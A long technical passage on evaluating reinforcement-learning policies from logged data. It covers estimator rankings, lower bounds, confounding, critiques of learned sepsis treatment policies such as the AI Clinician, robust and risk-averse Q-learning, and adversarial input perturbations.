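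For a designer who only has to choose between policies, ranking them correctly matters more than estimating their values accurately. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested how well estimators rank policies for simulated robots, using a benchmark called DOPE. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated order is correct and about 0 if it is no better than chance. The correlation was 0.69 when the data were varied and the policies had learned from those same data, but 0.25 under harder conditions. In those conditions, fitted Q-evaluation had the smallest errors and was best at picking a good policy, while importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the whole set better. On some tasks, one version of fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, which is the most dangerous mistake an estimator can make when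 it is used to choose a policy.

More recent comparisons have not settled the matter. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) evaluated four policies for retrieving the documents used in a health insurer's decisions. Weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation ranked the same two policies lowest but put different policies first. The paper reports that the ranking agrees with rollouts, but at most one of the two estimators' rankings can agree fully. Both estimates also came from the training data.

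### How often a worse policy passes

Kiyohara and colleagues examined how many bad policies a designer would approve by accepting every policy whose estimated value is higher than the current one's. They applied this rule to 210 policies trained with an ordinary reward model and 210 trained with a conservative one, using 50,000 fresh records from the behaviour policy.

| Estimator | Worse policies approved (ordinary / conservative training) | Better policies rejected (ordinary / conservative training) |
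|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 100% / 100% | 0% / 4% |
| Doubly robust | 72% / 47% | 19% / 21% |
| Importance sampling | 10% / 32% | 78% / 42% |

(The paper swaps the usual names for the two kinds of error. The column headings here follow its discussion of the results.)

Estimates based on predicted rewards identified none of the bad policies. The doubly robust estimate uses records to correct its predictions, but new films have no records, so much of the overestimation remains.

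Importance sampling looks safer in this experiment because of the reward scale. It counts an unrecorded action as a reward of 0, which was the worst possible result because rewards were 0 or 1. If the only reward were a penalty of −1,000 for a collision, 0 would be the best possible result, and the same estimator would give higher estimates to policies that choose many unrecorded actions.

### What a data release must contain

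The person evaluating a policy sometimes receives only a simplified copy of the records. Suppose a hospital merges mild and severe cases, which are equally common, into one category. Doctors treated half of each group at random, and the survival rate was 60% with or without treatment. The new policy would treat only severe cases.

If treatment raises survival from 30% to 90% in severe cases and lowers it from 90% to 30% in mild ones, 90% of patients survive under the new policy. If the effects are reversed, 30% survive. Both possibilities produce the same released data, so collecting more records wouldn't help tell them apart.

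*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for a single decision, a release supports an evaluation if and only if each action's weight, π/π_b, is the same for all histories that share a released record. In the example, the weight for treatment is 2 in severe cases and 0 in mild ones, so the release does not support the evaluation. A release may support a comparison of two policies even if it doesn't support evaluating either one, because the comparison depends only on the difference between their weights.

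Their fix sorts the records into a limited number of categories, grouping those with similar weights. In 24 tasks with data from a video recommender, using up to 64 categories reduced the average uncertainty in comparisons by a median of 93%. However, the right categories depend on the policies being evaluated, so a hospital that releases data before anyone has proposed a policy should keep as much detail as privacy allows.

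*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, for sequential decisions, importance sampling and doubly robust estimation also need whole episodes in order, not just a table of unconnected transitions.

### High-confidence lower bounds

A careful designer approves a policy only if a lower bound on its value exceeds the value of present practice. Kiyohara and colleagues use a bound that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015. It caps each weight at a limit τ and sets *z*ᵢ = min(*w*ᵢ, τ) × *G*ᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is above

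$$\bar z-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{N-1}}-\frac{7\,z_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

where *z̄* is the average and *z*_max is τ times the highest possible return. The designer chooses τ on a small, separate part of the data. Returns must not be negative, because capping the weight of a penalty would make the policy look better. A designer with negative returns can add a constant to all of them first.

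Suppose there are 10,000 records, the survival rate among those that match the new policy is 90%, and δ = 0.05. If each record has one decision and half the records match, the lower bound on the new policy's survival rate is 0.87. If each record has 10 decisions and 10 records match, the bound is −0.79 without a cap, and no cap raises it above zero. A survival rate can't be negative, so the bound in this case doesn't rule out any survival rate.

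In the film recommender, Kiyohara and colleagues used the bound to restrict training, and none of the 210 resulting policies fell below the 95% limit. However, the restriction also meant that the policies hardly ever chose new films. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the bound requires data that had no influence on the policy, and the training procedure adjusted its penalty 10,000 times using the same half of the data that it used for the bound.

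### Hidden confounding and model error

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Its calculation assumes that the records contain every cause that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If one is missing, there is hidden confounding.

Suppose half of all patients are frail, and doctors can see this but nobody records it. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in frail patients and from 90% to 100% in the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, and overall survival is 75%. Among patients who didn't get the drug, survival is 82%, because most of them were not frail. A policy of never giving the drug therefore appears to raise survival from 75% to 82%, but would lower it to 70%.

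With 10,000 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 83%. More records would narrow the interval around 82%, which is the wrong value. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all give 82%, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away a result, using a measure such as the E-value. Rhee's stroke policy seemed to improve on the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37, so only an extremely strong unrecorded cause could have explained the improvement away. But the reward, based on disability after three months, largely reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. When Rhee used a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival and subtracted that prediction from the reward, the improvement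 fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

In theory, this subtraction doesn't change a comparison between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The drop therefore suggests errors in the fitted values or the learned policy that neither the p-value nor the E-value had revealed. Rhee is the sole author, works for a company and used one national registry. The subtraction may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit. Still, a designer can easily repeat the test.

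### An order of checks

The designer checks coverage first, because no later calculation can make up for missing records. For each group of states in the hazard analysis, the designer counts how often the records contain the action the new policy would take. Where the records almost never contain that action, the policy should fall back on current practice or the designer should collect more data.

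The effective sample size comes next, overall and for each group. Rhee proposes a minimum of 10% of the records, although nobody has validated that threshold elsewhere. The absolute number matters more than the percentage, because with an effective sample of 94 and a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, the expected number of cases is less than 0.1.

If the sample is large enough, the designer can compare weighted importance sampling with fitted Q-evaluation. If the estimates differ by more than their intervals allow, the designer should find out why before choosing one. The doubly robust estimate is less useful as a third check because it combines elements of both. Each method should also reproduce the known average return of recorded practice. The designer should choose the methods' settings carefully too, because tuning them generally requires online data, according to *Fully Offline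 Reinforcement Learning*.

The final estimate must come from data that played no part in training or selecting the policy. If 20 candidate policies are all as good as present practice and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear better. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) makes the same point about laboratory decisions and recommends fixing the rule and the threshold before looking at the held-out sample. The designer should then use that sample only once, to evaluate a single policy. Anyone who changes the policy after seeing a poor result needs new data for the next test.

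Held-out records come from the same doctors and hospital as the training data, so they share any gaps and hidden causes in that data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, accepts off-policy evaluation for choosing between policies but not for validating behaviour that is absent from the records.

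## Checking treatment policies learned from patient records

The AI Clinician is a treatment policy for sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and four co-authors published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, and most later research on sepsis policies copies parts of its design. Researchers have since counted its hazardous recommendations, changed the length of its time steps, estimated the value of similar policies and planned bedside studies.

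### The design and the objections

The AI Clinician has the same basic design as the ICU-Sepsis benchmark: four-hour steps, states formed by a clustering program, and a table of values for 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses (five levels of each). According to *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the reward depends only on survival and is positive if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative otherwise.

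The developers used weighted importance sampling to estimate the policy's value from hospital records. Rhee notes that they reported better estimated survival under the policy than under the doctors' own treatment.

In a 2019 paper, Russell Jeter and three colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment. One of their objections, according to Sun and Tang (2025) in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, was that four-hour steps may be too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. The field still kept the four-hour step, which was used in 11 of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, including Jeter's own.

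Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare in the same year. Rhee counts seven pitfalls described in them, including a poor choice of estimator and too little analysis of confounding. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote the guidelines.

Intensive care also has its own hidden confounder, the decision to move a patient to comfort care, which the records don't label. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors for this reason, not because the patient has recovered. Such decisions may be common, since the share of patients dying in intensive care who had life support withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84% across studies. A policy that imitates doctors could learn to stop vasopressors in the sickest patients. A method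 that estimates values could instead attribute these patients' deaths to stopping the drug and so overestimate its value.

### Counting hazardous recommendations

Festor and colleagues, including Komorowski, assessed the AI Clinician by how often it recommends something dangerous rather than by its value estimates. They defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and the literature, then looked for them in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

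| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

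Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions in all, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The difference was statistically significant for every hazard except withholding fluid from patients with low central venous pressure. That comparison had only 661 decision points, too few to detect a difference smaller than about five percentage points.

The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, which was 12% below the doctors' total. A penalty lowers an action's value but doesn't forbid it. If the retrained policy is still a table that gives every patient in a cluster the same dose, it also can't give a patient with dangerously low blood pressure a different dose from one in the same cluster whose pressure is just acceptable.

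These counts don't depend on the value estimates, so they could be right even if the values are badly wrong. But they cover only situations that arose under the doctors' treatment. If a policy gives less fluid for 12 hours, patients may end up in conditions that don't appear in the records, and the counts don't include what the policy would recommend for them.

A decision labelled hazardous may also be right for a particular patient. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors chose to tolerate it. A patient with a brain injury may need high blood pressure. Some untreated patients may have been receiving comfort care, although the team selected the data to limit the effect of such missing context. The significance tests also treat all decisions as independent, but many come from the same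 patients, so the p-values are probably too small.

The value estimates in the same study are less trustworthy. They were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the reward is +100 for survival and -100 for death, a value of 99.5 means that more than 99.7% of patients survive, and a value of 0 means that about half of the doctors' patients die, both of which are hard to believe. The 25th and 75th percentiles of 2,000 resampled estimates for the original policy were both 99.5. Weighted importance sampling can produce such a result when a few survivors have nearly all the weight.

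### What time steps do to the records

Intensive-care data are recorded at irregular intervals. A nurse may measure blood glucose three times in an hour and then not again until the evening. Designers usually divide each record into time windows of equal length, a practice called binning, and combine the measurements and doses in each window.

Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 1 pm and a nurse raises the insulin dose at 1:30. If the records are divided into four-hour windows, both events fall between noon and 4 pm. A state built from that window's measurements includes readings taken after the nurse acted, so the policy learns from information that nobody had at the time. To avoid this, designers take the state from the previous window, 8 am to noon. But then insulin appears to rise while glucose is normal, and glucose appears to jump afterward, as if the insulin had caused it.

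Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for such reversals in the records of real intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same time window, binning reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and wider windows made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose.

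They then measured the harm in a simulator with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies of automated insulin systems. A trained policy stood in for a competent doctor and made decisions at irregular intervals. The team trained three kinds of policy on the resulting records and on each resampled version of them, then ran every policy in the simulator.

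| Training data | Result in the simulator | Accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original irregular times | Both value-based methods clearly beat the simulated doctor | Reasonably accurate |
| Filled in to one decision every 10 minutes | One method slightly beat the simulated doctor, the others did not | Reasonably accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No method beat the simulated doctor | Severe overestimates |
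| Four-hour windows | Every method did worse than the simulated doctor | Severe overestimates |

For policies trained on binned data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies earned. Binning had created false patterns that the policies learned to exploit, and fitted Q-evaluation used the same binned data, so it had the same false patterns. With the 10-minute data, the value estimates were fairly accurate, but most of the policies were unimpressive.

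Few other clinical studies can compare their estimates with true returns. But the virtual patients had diabetes, not sepsis, and the simulator chose the times between decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also suggest that their simulator may be more sensitive to lost information than real care, because it provides fewer measurements. The size of the error in sepsis is therefore unknown, though fluids and vasopressors also need adjusting more often than every four hours.

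Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours for sepsis treatment, using 18,377 intensive-care stays. They gave 100 points for survival and none for death, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate in per cent. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.1. To make the comparison fair, they tested every policy on data with each step length.

On one-hour data, the policies trained with one-hour and two-hour steps scored 95.8 and 96.3, while the one trained with eight-hour steps scored 93.3. The 95% intervals for the two-hour and eight-hour policies overlap (94.1 to 98.0 and 91.6 to 96.4). When Sun and Tang used a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour during training, the eight-hour policy scored highest, but with an effective sample size of only 16. They favour the shorter steps for their overall stability. Their results can't show which step length would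 save more patients, because no policy was tried on a patient or in a simulator.

Shorter time steps also make evaluation harder, because each episode contains more decisions on which the policy and the doctors can differ. On about 2,750 test stays, the policies that Sun and Tang preferred had an effective sample size above 300 with eight-hour steps but at most 50 with one-hour steps.

They also found that estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample was small and fell as the sample grew. Chance alone can produce such high estimates. With ten equally weighted records and a true survival rate of 94.1%, there is a 54% chance that all ten patients survived, which would make the estimate 100%. A designer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with very little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing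 a policy, but they had to rely on judgement to decide what it should be.

### Estimated gains over doctors

Researchers have continued to claim that learned policies would outperform doctors. Rhee cites earlier clinical studies that reported improvements of 10 percentage points and 32%. Rhee tried several families of algorithms for stroke patients, all with the same reward, and found no evidence that any of them improved on the doctors. When the outcome was disability after one year, a policy appeared to gain 0.0133 over the doctors, but the difference fell to −0.0004 once Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival.

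In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a conservative Q-learning policy on data from 3,070 patients. Glucocorticoids are steroids that reduce inflammation, and doctors disagree about their use in sepsis. Using fitted Q-evaluation, the team estimated the policy's value at 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96) and the doctors' at 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87). These narrow intervals don't overlap, and the intervals from a second database didn't either.

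But the doctors' estimated value is impossible under the paper's stated rewards. The final reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so it averages about 0.23. The paper's richer reward function adds at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood glucose, and episodes last at most seven days. Even if every patient improved by the maximum every day, the average return would be below 1.3. Unless the team rescaled the rewards, the estimate for the doctors is too high by more than 0.5, which is over five times the claimed gain of 0.10.

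Results from the second database also cast doubt on the value estimates. A smaller share of its patients died (32.3%), yet the estimated value of the doctors' treatment was lower, at 1.71.

Coverage is a problem here too. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, yet their policy mainly changes treatment by giving steroids less often. The data include days when a patient received no steroid, but few or no patients who never received any.

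### Why a narrow interval does not settle the question

Researchers often use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for fitted Q-evaluation. They resample the patients with replacement hundreds of times and recalculate the network's average prediction each time. If they keep the network fixed, the interval shows only how much its predictions vary between patients. For example, if the network predicts 0.9 for every patient, the interval has zero width, however wrong that prediction is.

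Sun and Tang's intervals for fitted Q-evaluation are mostly a few tenths of a point wide, and several don't contain the estimate they accompany. For one policy, the estimate is 94.38, but the interval runs from 94.69 to 94.90.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check such an interval. In their system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments, and a separate network picks the one with the highest estimated value, usually after discarding treatments on which its estimates disagree. The final reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, so true values must lie between −1 and 1. The team evaluated this policy and several others on 500 patients from MIMIC-III.

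| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as modelled from the records | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 (0.553 to 0.581) | 500 |
| Network trained to copy doctors | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 (0.570 to 0.597) | 2.5 |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 (0.379 to 0.411) | 1.0 |
| SARSA policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 (0.639 to 0.654) | 1.0 |
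| Language model with value-based choice | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 (0.676 to 0.695) | 1.9 |

Under the SARSA policy, most patients would die according to one estimator, and more than 80% would survive according to the other. The doubly robust estimate for this policy is nearly useless because one patient has practically all the weight in its correction, and the one for random doses isn't even a possible value. These failures don't show that fitted Q-evaluation is right, though. Its interval for the SARSA policy is only 0.015 wide because the calculation leaves out any error in the network.

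We can check the doctors' row directly, because the records show how their patients fared. Of the 500 patients, 15.2% died, and the average stay lasted 9.6 steps. With γ = 0.99, the average return must have been at least 0.61, even with the least favourable timing of deaths. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.567, and even the upper end of its interval, 0.581, is below that minimum. If the doubly robust value of 0.667 is right for the doctors, where all the weights are equal, fitted Q-evaluation is 0.10 too low, an error nearly as large as the 0.118 gain it reports for the language-model policy.

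The network trained to copy doctors should have about the same value as the doctors' own policy, but its doubly robust estimate is −0.481. The importance weights multiply small differences between two models of the same behaviour at every step, until the estimate depends mostly on two or three patients.

Pei and colleagues claim that their policy gains 0.214 over the doctors, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and note that both estimators favour it. However, the two estimators are not independent, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation. Its correction to those predictions uses an effective sample of fewer than two patients. The paper reports these figures, warns that the intervals ignore the effect of retraining and says that any clinical use would need a prospective study first.

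At a second hospital, in Beijing, the team mixed each new policy with the doctors' behaviour so that no treatment was more than 20 times as likely, or less than a twentieth as likely, as under the doctors alone. They also chose the strength of the mixture to keep the effective sample size above a minimum. With 571 patients, the estimated gain shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the policy's advantage was no longer clear when the comparison was limited to what the records could support. This doesn't prove that the original gain was false, because mixing moves a policy's value closer to the doctors'.

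The choice of estimator can also determine which treatment looks better. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid to sepsis patients with never giving it, using an organ failure score where lower is better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping intervals. An estimator designed for records in which some actions are hidden gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that don't overlap. The second estimator might be more accurate, but its narrower interval is valid only if its assumptions about the hidden actions are correct.

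Another option is to learn a simulator of patients from the records and run the policy in it. *EHR-MPC* (2026) does this for sepsis and argues that neither a learned simulator nor off-policy evaluation is enough alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either one. Comparing the two can expose an error that only one method makes, such as one caused by a few extreme weights. It can't expose a bias that both methods pick up from the records. For example, if doctors stopped vasopressors in dying patients, the simulated patients will also tend to die when the policy stops vasopressors.

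### What a curve of value against survival can show

Papers often support their value estimates with a graph. Zhang and colleagues used SARSA to estimate a value for each patient, sorted the patients into 20 groups by value and plotted the survival rate in each group. Patients with higher values survived more often, which the team took as evidence that a policy with a higher value would save more lives.

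The graph shows that the values can separate patients likely to survive from those likely to die. With a clear scale, it could also be used to test the values' accuracy. If the reward is 1 for survival, −1 for death and 0 for everything else, about 60% of a group with a value of 0.2 should survive, apart from a small effect of discounting. A flat or falling curve would be a good reason to reject the values.

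A rising curve doesn't show that the values rank treatments correctly, because outcomes usually differ much more between patients than between treatments. Suppose half the patients have mild sepsis and a 95% chance of survival, and half have severe sepsis and a 60% chance. A steroid lowers both figures by five points. The curve would still rise steeply if the values left out the steroid's effect, or even if they included it as a five-point benefit, because the gap between mild and severe cases is 35 points. In the second case, a greedy policy based on the values would give everyone the steroid, and five more patients in every hundred would die than if no one received it.

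To test the ranking, researchers have to compare similar patients who received different treatments. Hidden confounding can distort that comparison when it relies on patient records, but assigning treatments at random prevents this.

### From shadow mode to a randomised trial

Before a trial, developers can run a policy in shadow mode, where it receives real patient data but does not influence care. The registration of Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier study of this kind, XP1. The investigators gave off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of pseudonymised patient data, together with the AI Clinician's output. They wanted to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety in current British patients. The registration gives no results from XP1.

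Such a study can reveal broken data connections, doses that experts consider unsafe and groups of patients for whom the policy makes strange recommendations. It can't show whether the recommended doses improve survival, because the recommendations don't affect treatment.

XP2 is designed to run the AI Clinician in real time on dedicated computers in four intensive-care units in London, where senior doctors will evaluate it. The planned enrolment is 64 doctors and patients combined. Patients must be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and must have no limits on their treatment, such as a decision against vasopressors. The second requirement excludes most patients who might be moving to comfort care, although the training records may still include them. In early 2026 the register listed the study as not yet enrolling.

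Imperial College London describes XP2 as an observational test of feasibility, in preparation for a large randomised trial at several hospitals. Sepsis affects about 250,000 people a year in the UK and kills 48,000 of them, or 19%. At that death rate, a trial would need about 5,800 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality of two percentage points. A study with 64 participants is too small to show whether the software saves lives, but it can show whether the software works and whether doctors find its advice acceptable.

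Trials are rare in this field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from records. Of these, 45 evaluated the policy only on historical data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people, one of them on insulin for diabetes. At least 47 of the 50 policies therefore had no evidence from a randomised trial when they were published.

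## Testing a policy under changed and hostile conditions

Rollouts and clinical trials measure a policy under the conditions during the test. If those conditions change afterwards, value estimates that were accurate can become wrong, and a correct ranking of policies can reverse.

### Four kinds of change

Transition probabilities can change. A car needs more room to stop on a wet road, so pulling out leads to more collisions than it did in training on dry roads. Even if the car observes its surroundings perfectly, its value estimates are still based on dry roads.

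Noise and delay make observations inaccurate. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and receives its camera images 0.2 seconds late acts on a position that is 4 metres out of date. A policy can then cause harm even if its table of values is exact. In the cliff-walking task, the best policy moves right along the edge and turns down in the last column, where the goal is. If a sensor reports a position one column too far to the right, the learner turns down too early and steps off the cliff. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows the same problem in a grid, without any neural network.

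An attacker looks for the inputs that do the most harm. Random noise rarely produces them, so a policy can pass thousands of noise tests and still fail under attack.

The system can also enter states outside the range of its training data, where a network still returns a value. Suppose a network trained on speeds of 30 to 50 km/h extrapolates braking distance linearly. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would predict that a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 36 metres, but the car needs 55. A monitor may flag such inputs during operation, but only testing shows how the policy responds to them.

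### How a small change reverses a ranking

Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −500 if it fails, while another always gives 3. If the first fails with probability 0.01, its expected reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so a greedy policy chooses it. At a failure probability of *p*, its expected reward is 10 − 510*p*, which drops below 3 when *p* exceeds 7/510, or about 0.014. Raising the failure probability by less than half a percentage point therefore reverses the ranking.

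A simulator can easily be wrong by that much. A common response is domain randomisation, which varies physical quantities such as mass and friction between training episodes. But ordinary training maximises the average return over those conditions. If the failure probability is 0.005 in half the episodes and 0.02 in the other half, the first action appears to be worth 3.6. Unless the policy can tell the two conditions apart, it takes that action in both.

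### Planning for the worst probabilities

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains all the probabilities that the designer wants to guard against. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits the fuller theory to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst probabilities in the set:

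$$Q_{\text{rob}}(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{rob}}(s',a')\Big]$$

𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the uncertainty set for action *a* in state *s*. If the set includes failure probabilities from 0.005 to 0.02, the risky action has a robust value of −0.2, and the policy chooses the action with a certain return of 3.

The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that rectangularity makes efficient computation possible. However, the resulting worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. For a drone, it might include a headwind at one point of the route and a tailwind a metre further on.

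Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, turned the equation into a form of Q-learning. In their uncertainty set, the usual probabilities apply with probability 1 − ρ, and with probability ρ the system may land in any state at all. The target becomes

$$\text{target}=R+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\rho\min_{s''}\max_{a'}Q(s'',a')\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets uses the next state the learner observed, and the second uses the worst state in the table. The method needs no transition model, and it converges to the optimal robust values under the same two step-size conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

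Wang and Zou trained the method on FrozenLake and CartPole in a simulator that sometimes moved the system to a random state, then tested it without these disturbances. Over 30 runs, it generally earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and the gap grew with the disturbances and with ρ. These results show that the method can learn well from an inaccurate simulator, but they don't show how it performs when conditions are harsher than in training. A separate taxi task tested the worst case, and there the method outperformed one that trains against an adversary.

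In a task without an end, the formula makes the policy more short-sighted, which matters for safety. Its worst-state term is the same for every action in every state, so it doesn't affect how actions are ranked. The resulting policy is the one that is optimal for the usual probabilities with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, that factor is 0.891, and a 1,000-point penalty 30 steps away counts as 31 points instead of 740.

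Jiao and Li (2026), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a set that lets a share σ of the probability move from the best next states to the worst. Their learner imitates this by replacing high-valued next states with a fixed bad one before each update. Their bound on the data needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$$

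where μ is again the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. (A second term, for the time the data take to settle into their long-run pattern, is left out here.) With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning. A larger set brings the values of different states closer together, which makes them easier to estimate.

### How large the set should be

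A robust policy that takes the certain 3 gives up 1.9 points per decision if the true failure probability is 0.01, but gains 3.2 if it is 0.02. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main challenge of robust optimisation as building an uncertainty set that is tractable without being overly conservative.

The designer can base the set on a confidence interval. Ten failures in 1,000 tries give a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.018. The upper end is above 0.014, so the robust policy takes the certain reward. With 100 failures in 10,000 tries, the upper end falls to about 0.012 and the risky action becomes acceptable. The interval covers only sampling error, so if the tries took place in a simulator, the designer has to widen the set to allow for differences between the simulator and the real world.

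Some measures of an uncertainty set's size are hard to interpret. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and a KL set contains every distribution whose divergence from the usual one is at most δ. In the example, the ranking reverses at δ = 0.0006, and at δ = 4.6 the set includes a failure probability of 1. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability, the learner plans only for the worst possible path. However large δ is, a KL set never includes an outcome that has zero probability in the original model.

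### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

Even if the probabilities are right, a designer may reject an action with a 1% chance of losing 500. Distributional methods support such a choice by estimating the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) describes the corresponding Bellman update, which sets the return distribution for a state and action to that of the reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

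Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, summarises the bad end of the distribution. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains it as the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. For the risky action, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% that fail and another 4% that earn 10:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{0.01\times(-500)+0.04\times10}{0.05}=-92$$

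The certain action has a CVaR of 3, so it now ranks first. It does so for every α below about 0.73.

The figure of −92 is also the ordinary average at a failure probability of 0.2. For a single decision, CVaR at 5% equals the worst average that can result if the probability of each outcome may rise up to twentyfold. However, an outcome whose estimated probability is zero stays at zero. After 100 tries of the risky action, there is a 37% chance that no failure has happened, and the estimated CVaR is then 10.

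More data may not fix a value estimate that misses rare failures. Many distributional networks store a limited number of quantiles, which are the returns at fixed positions between the worst and the best. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is the return at the 2.5% point. If failures make up only the worst 1% of returns and every other return is 10, all 20 quantiles are 10, even after a million tries.

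CVaR is also harder to optimise over many steps, because whether a loss of 50 puts a trajectory in the worst 5% depends on the rewards already collected, which the state usually leaves out. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, therefore add a variable to the state and run Q-learning on the enlarged table. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the shortcut of taking the action with the best CVaR at each step produced a noisy policy, with a worse CVaR than a simple method that optimises CVaR directly. A version that trained the distribution and the policy consistently matched the simple method but did not beat it.

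### Small changes to a deep Q-network's input

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) attacks game-playing networks by calculating how each pixel affects the output and shifting every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and moving any one pixel across that full range changes the gap between two action values by 0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction then changes the gap by 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the gap by only 0.01, so a noise test can miss the weakness.

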